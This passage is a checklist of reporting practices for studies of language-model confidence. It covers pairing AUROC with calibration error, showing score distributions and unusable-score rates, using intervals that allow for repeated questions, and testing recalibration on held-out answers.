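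- A ranking measure such as AUROC together with a calibration measure such as ECE, as Kim and Kang recommend. Accuracy and average confidence should appear beside them, because ECE alone doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend reporting the signed difference between confidence and accuracy for this reason.
- The distribution of the scores, including the number of answers in each bin and the share tied at the highest value. The Brier score of a constant equal to the accuracy, m(1 − m), is a useful baseline, because a score that does worse would be less accurate as a probability than that constant.
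- Whether the ranking measure compares responses to the same question or to different questions. A study that reports a binned correlation should also give the correlation for individual answers.
- Intervals that allow for repeated use of the same questions. Ding's 265,000 samples cover only 394 questions, so treating every sample as independent would make the results look far more certain than they are.
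- How many answers had no usable score. With one prompt wording, Karmakar and Chatterjee could read a stated confidence from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's responses on a sentiment task. An average over the few usable responses would say little about the rest.
- Results before and after any recalibration, on answers that played no part in fitting it. If the system will face other kinds of question or other prompts, the researchers should test the same conversion on those without refitting it.
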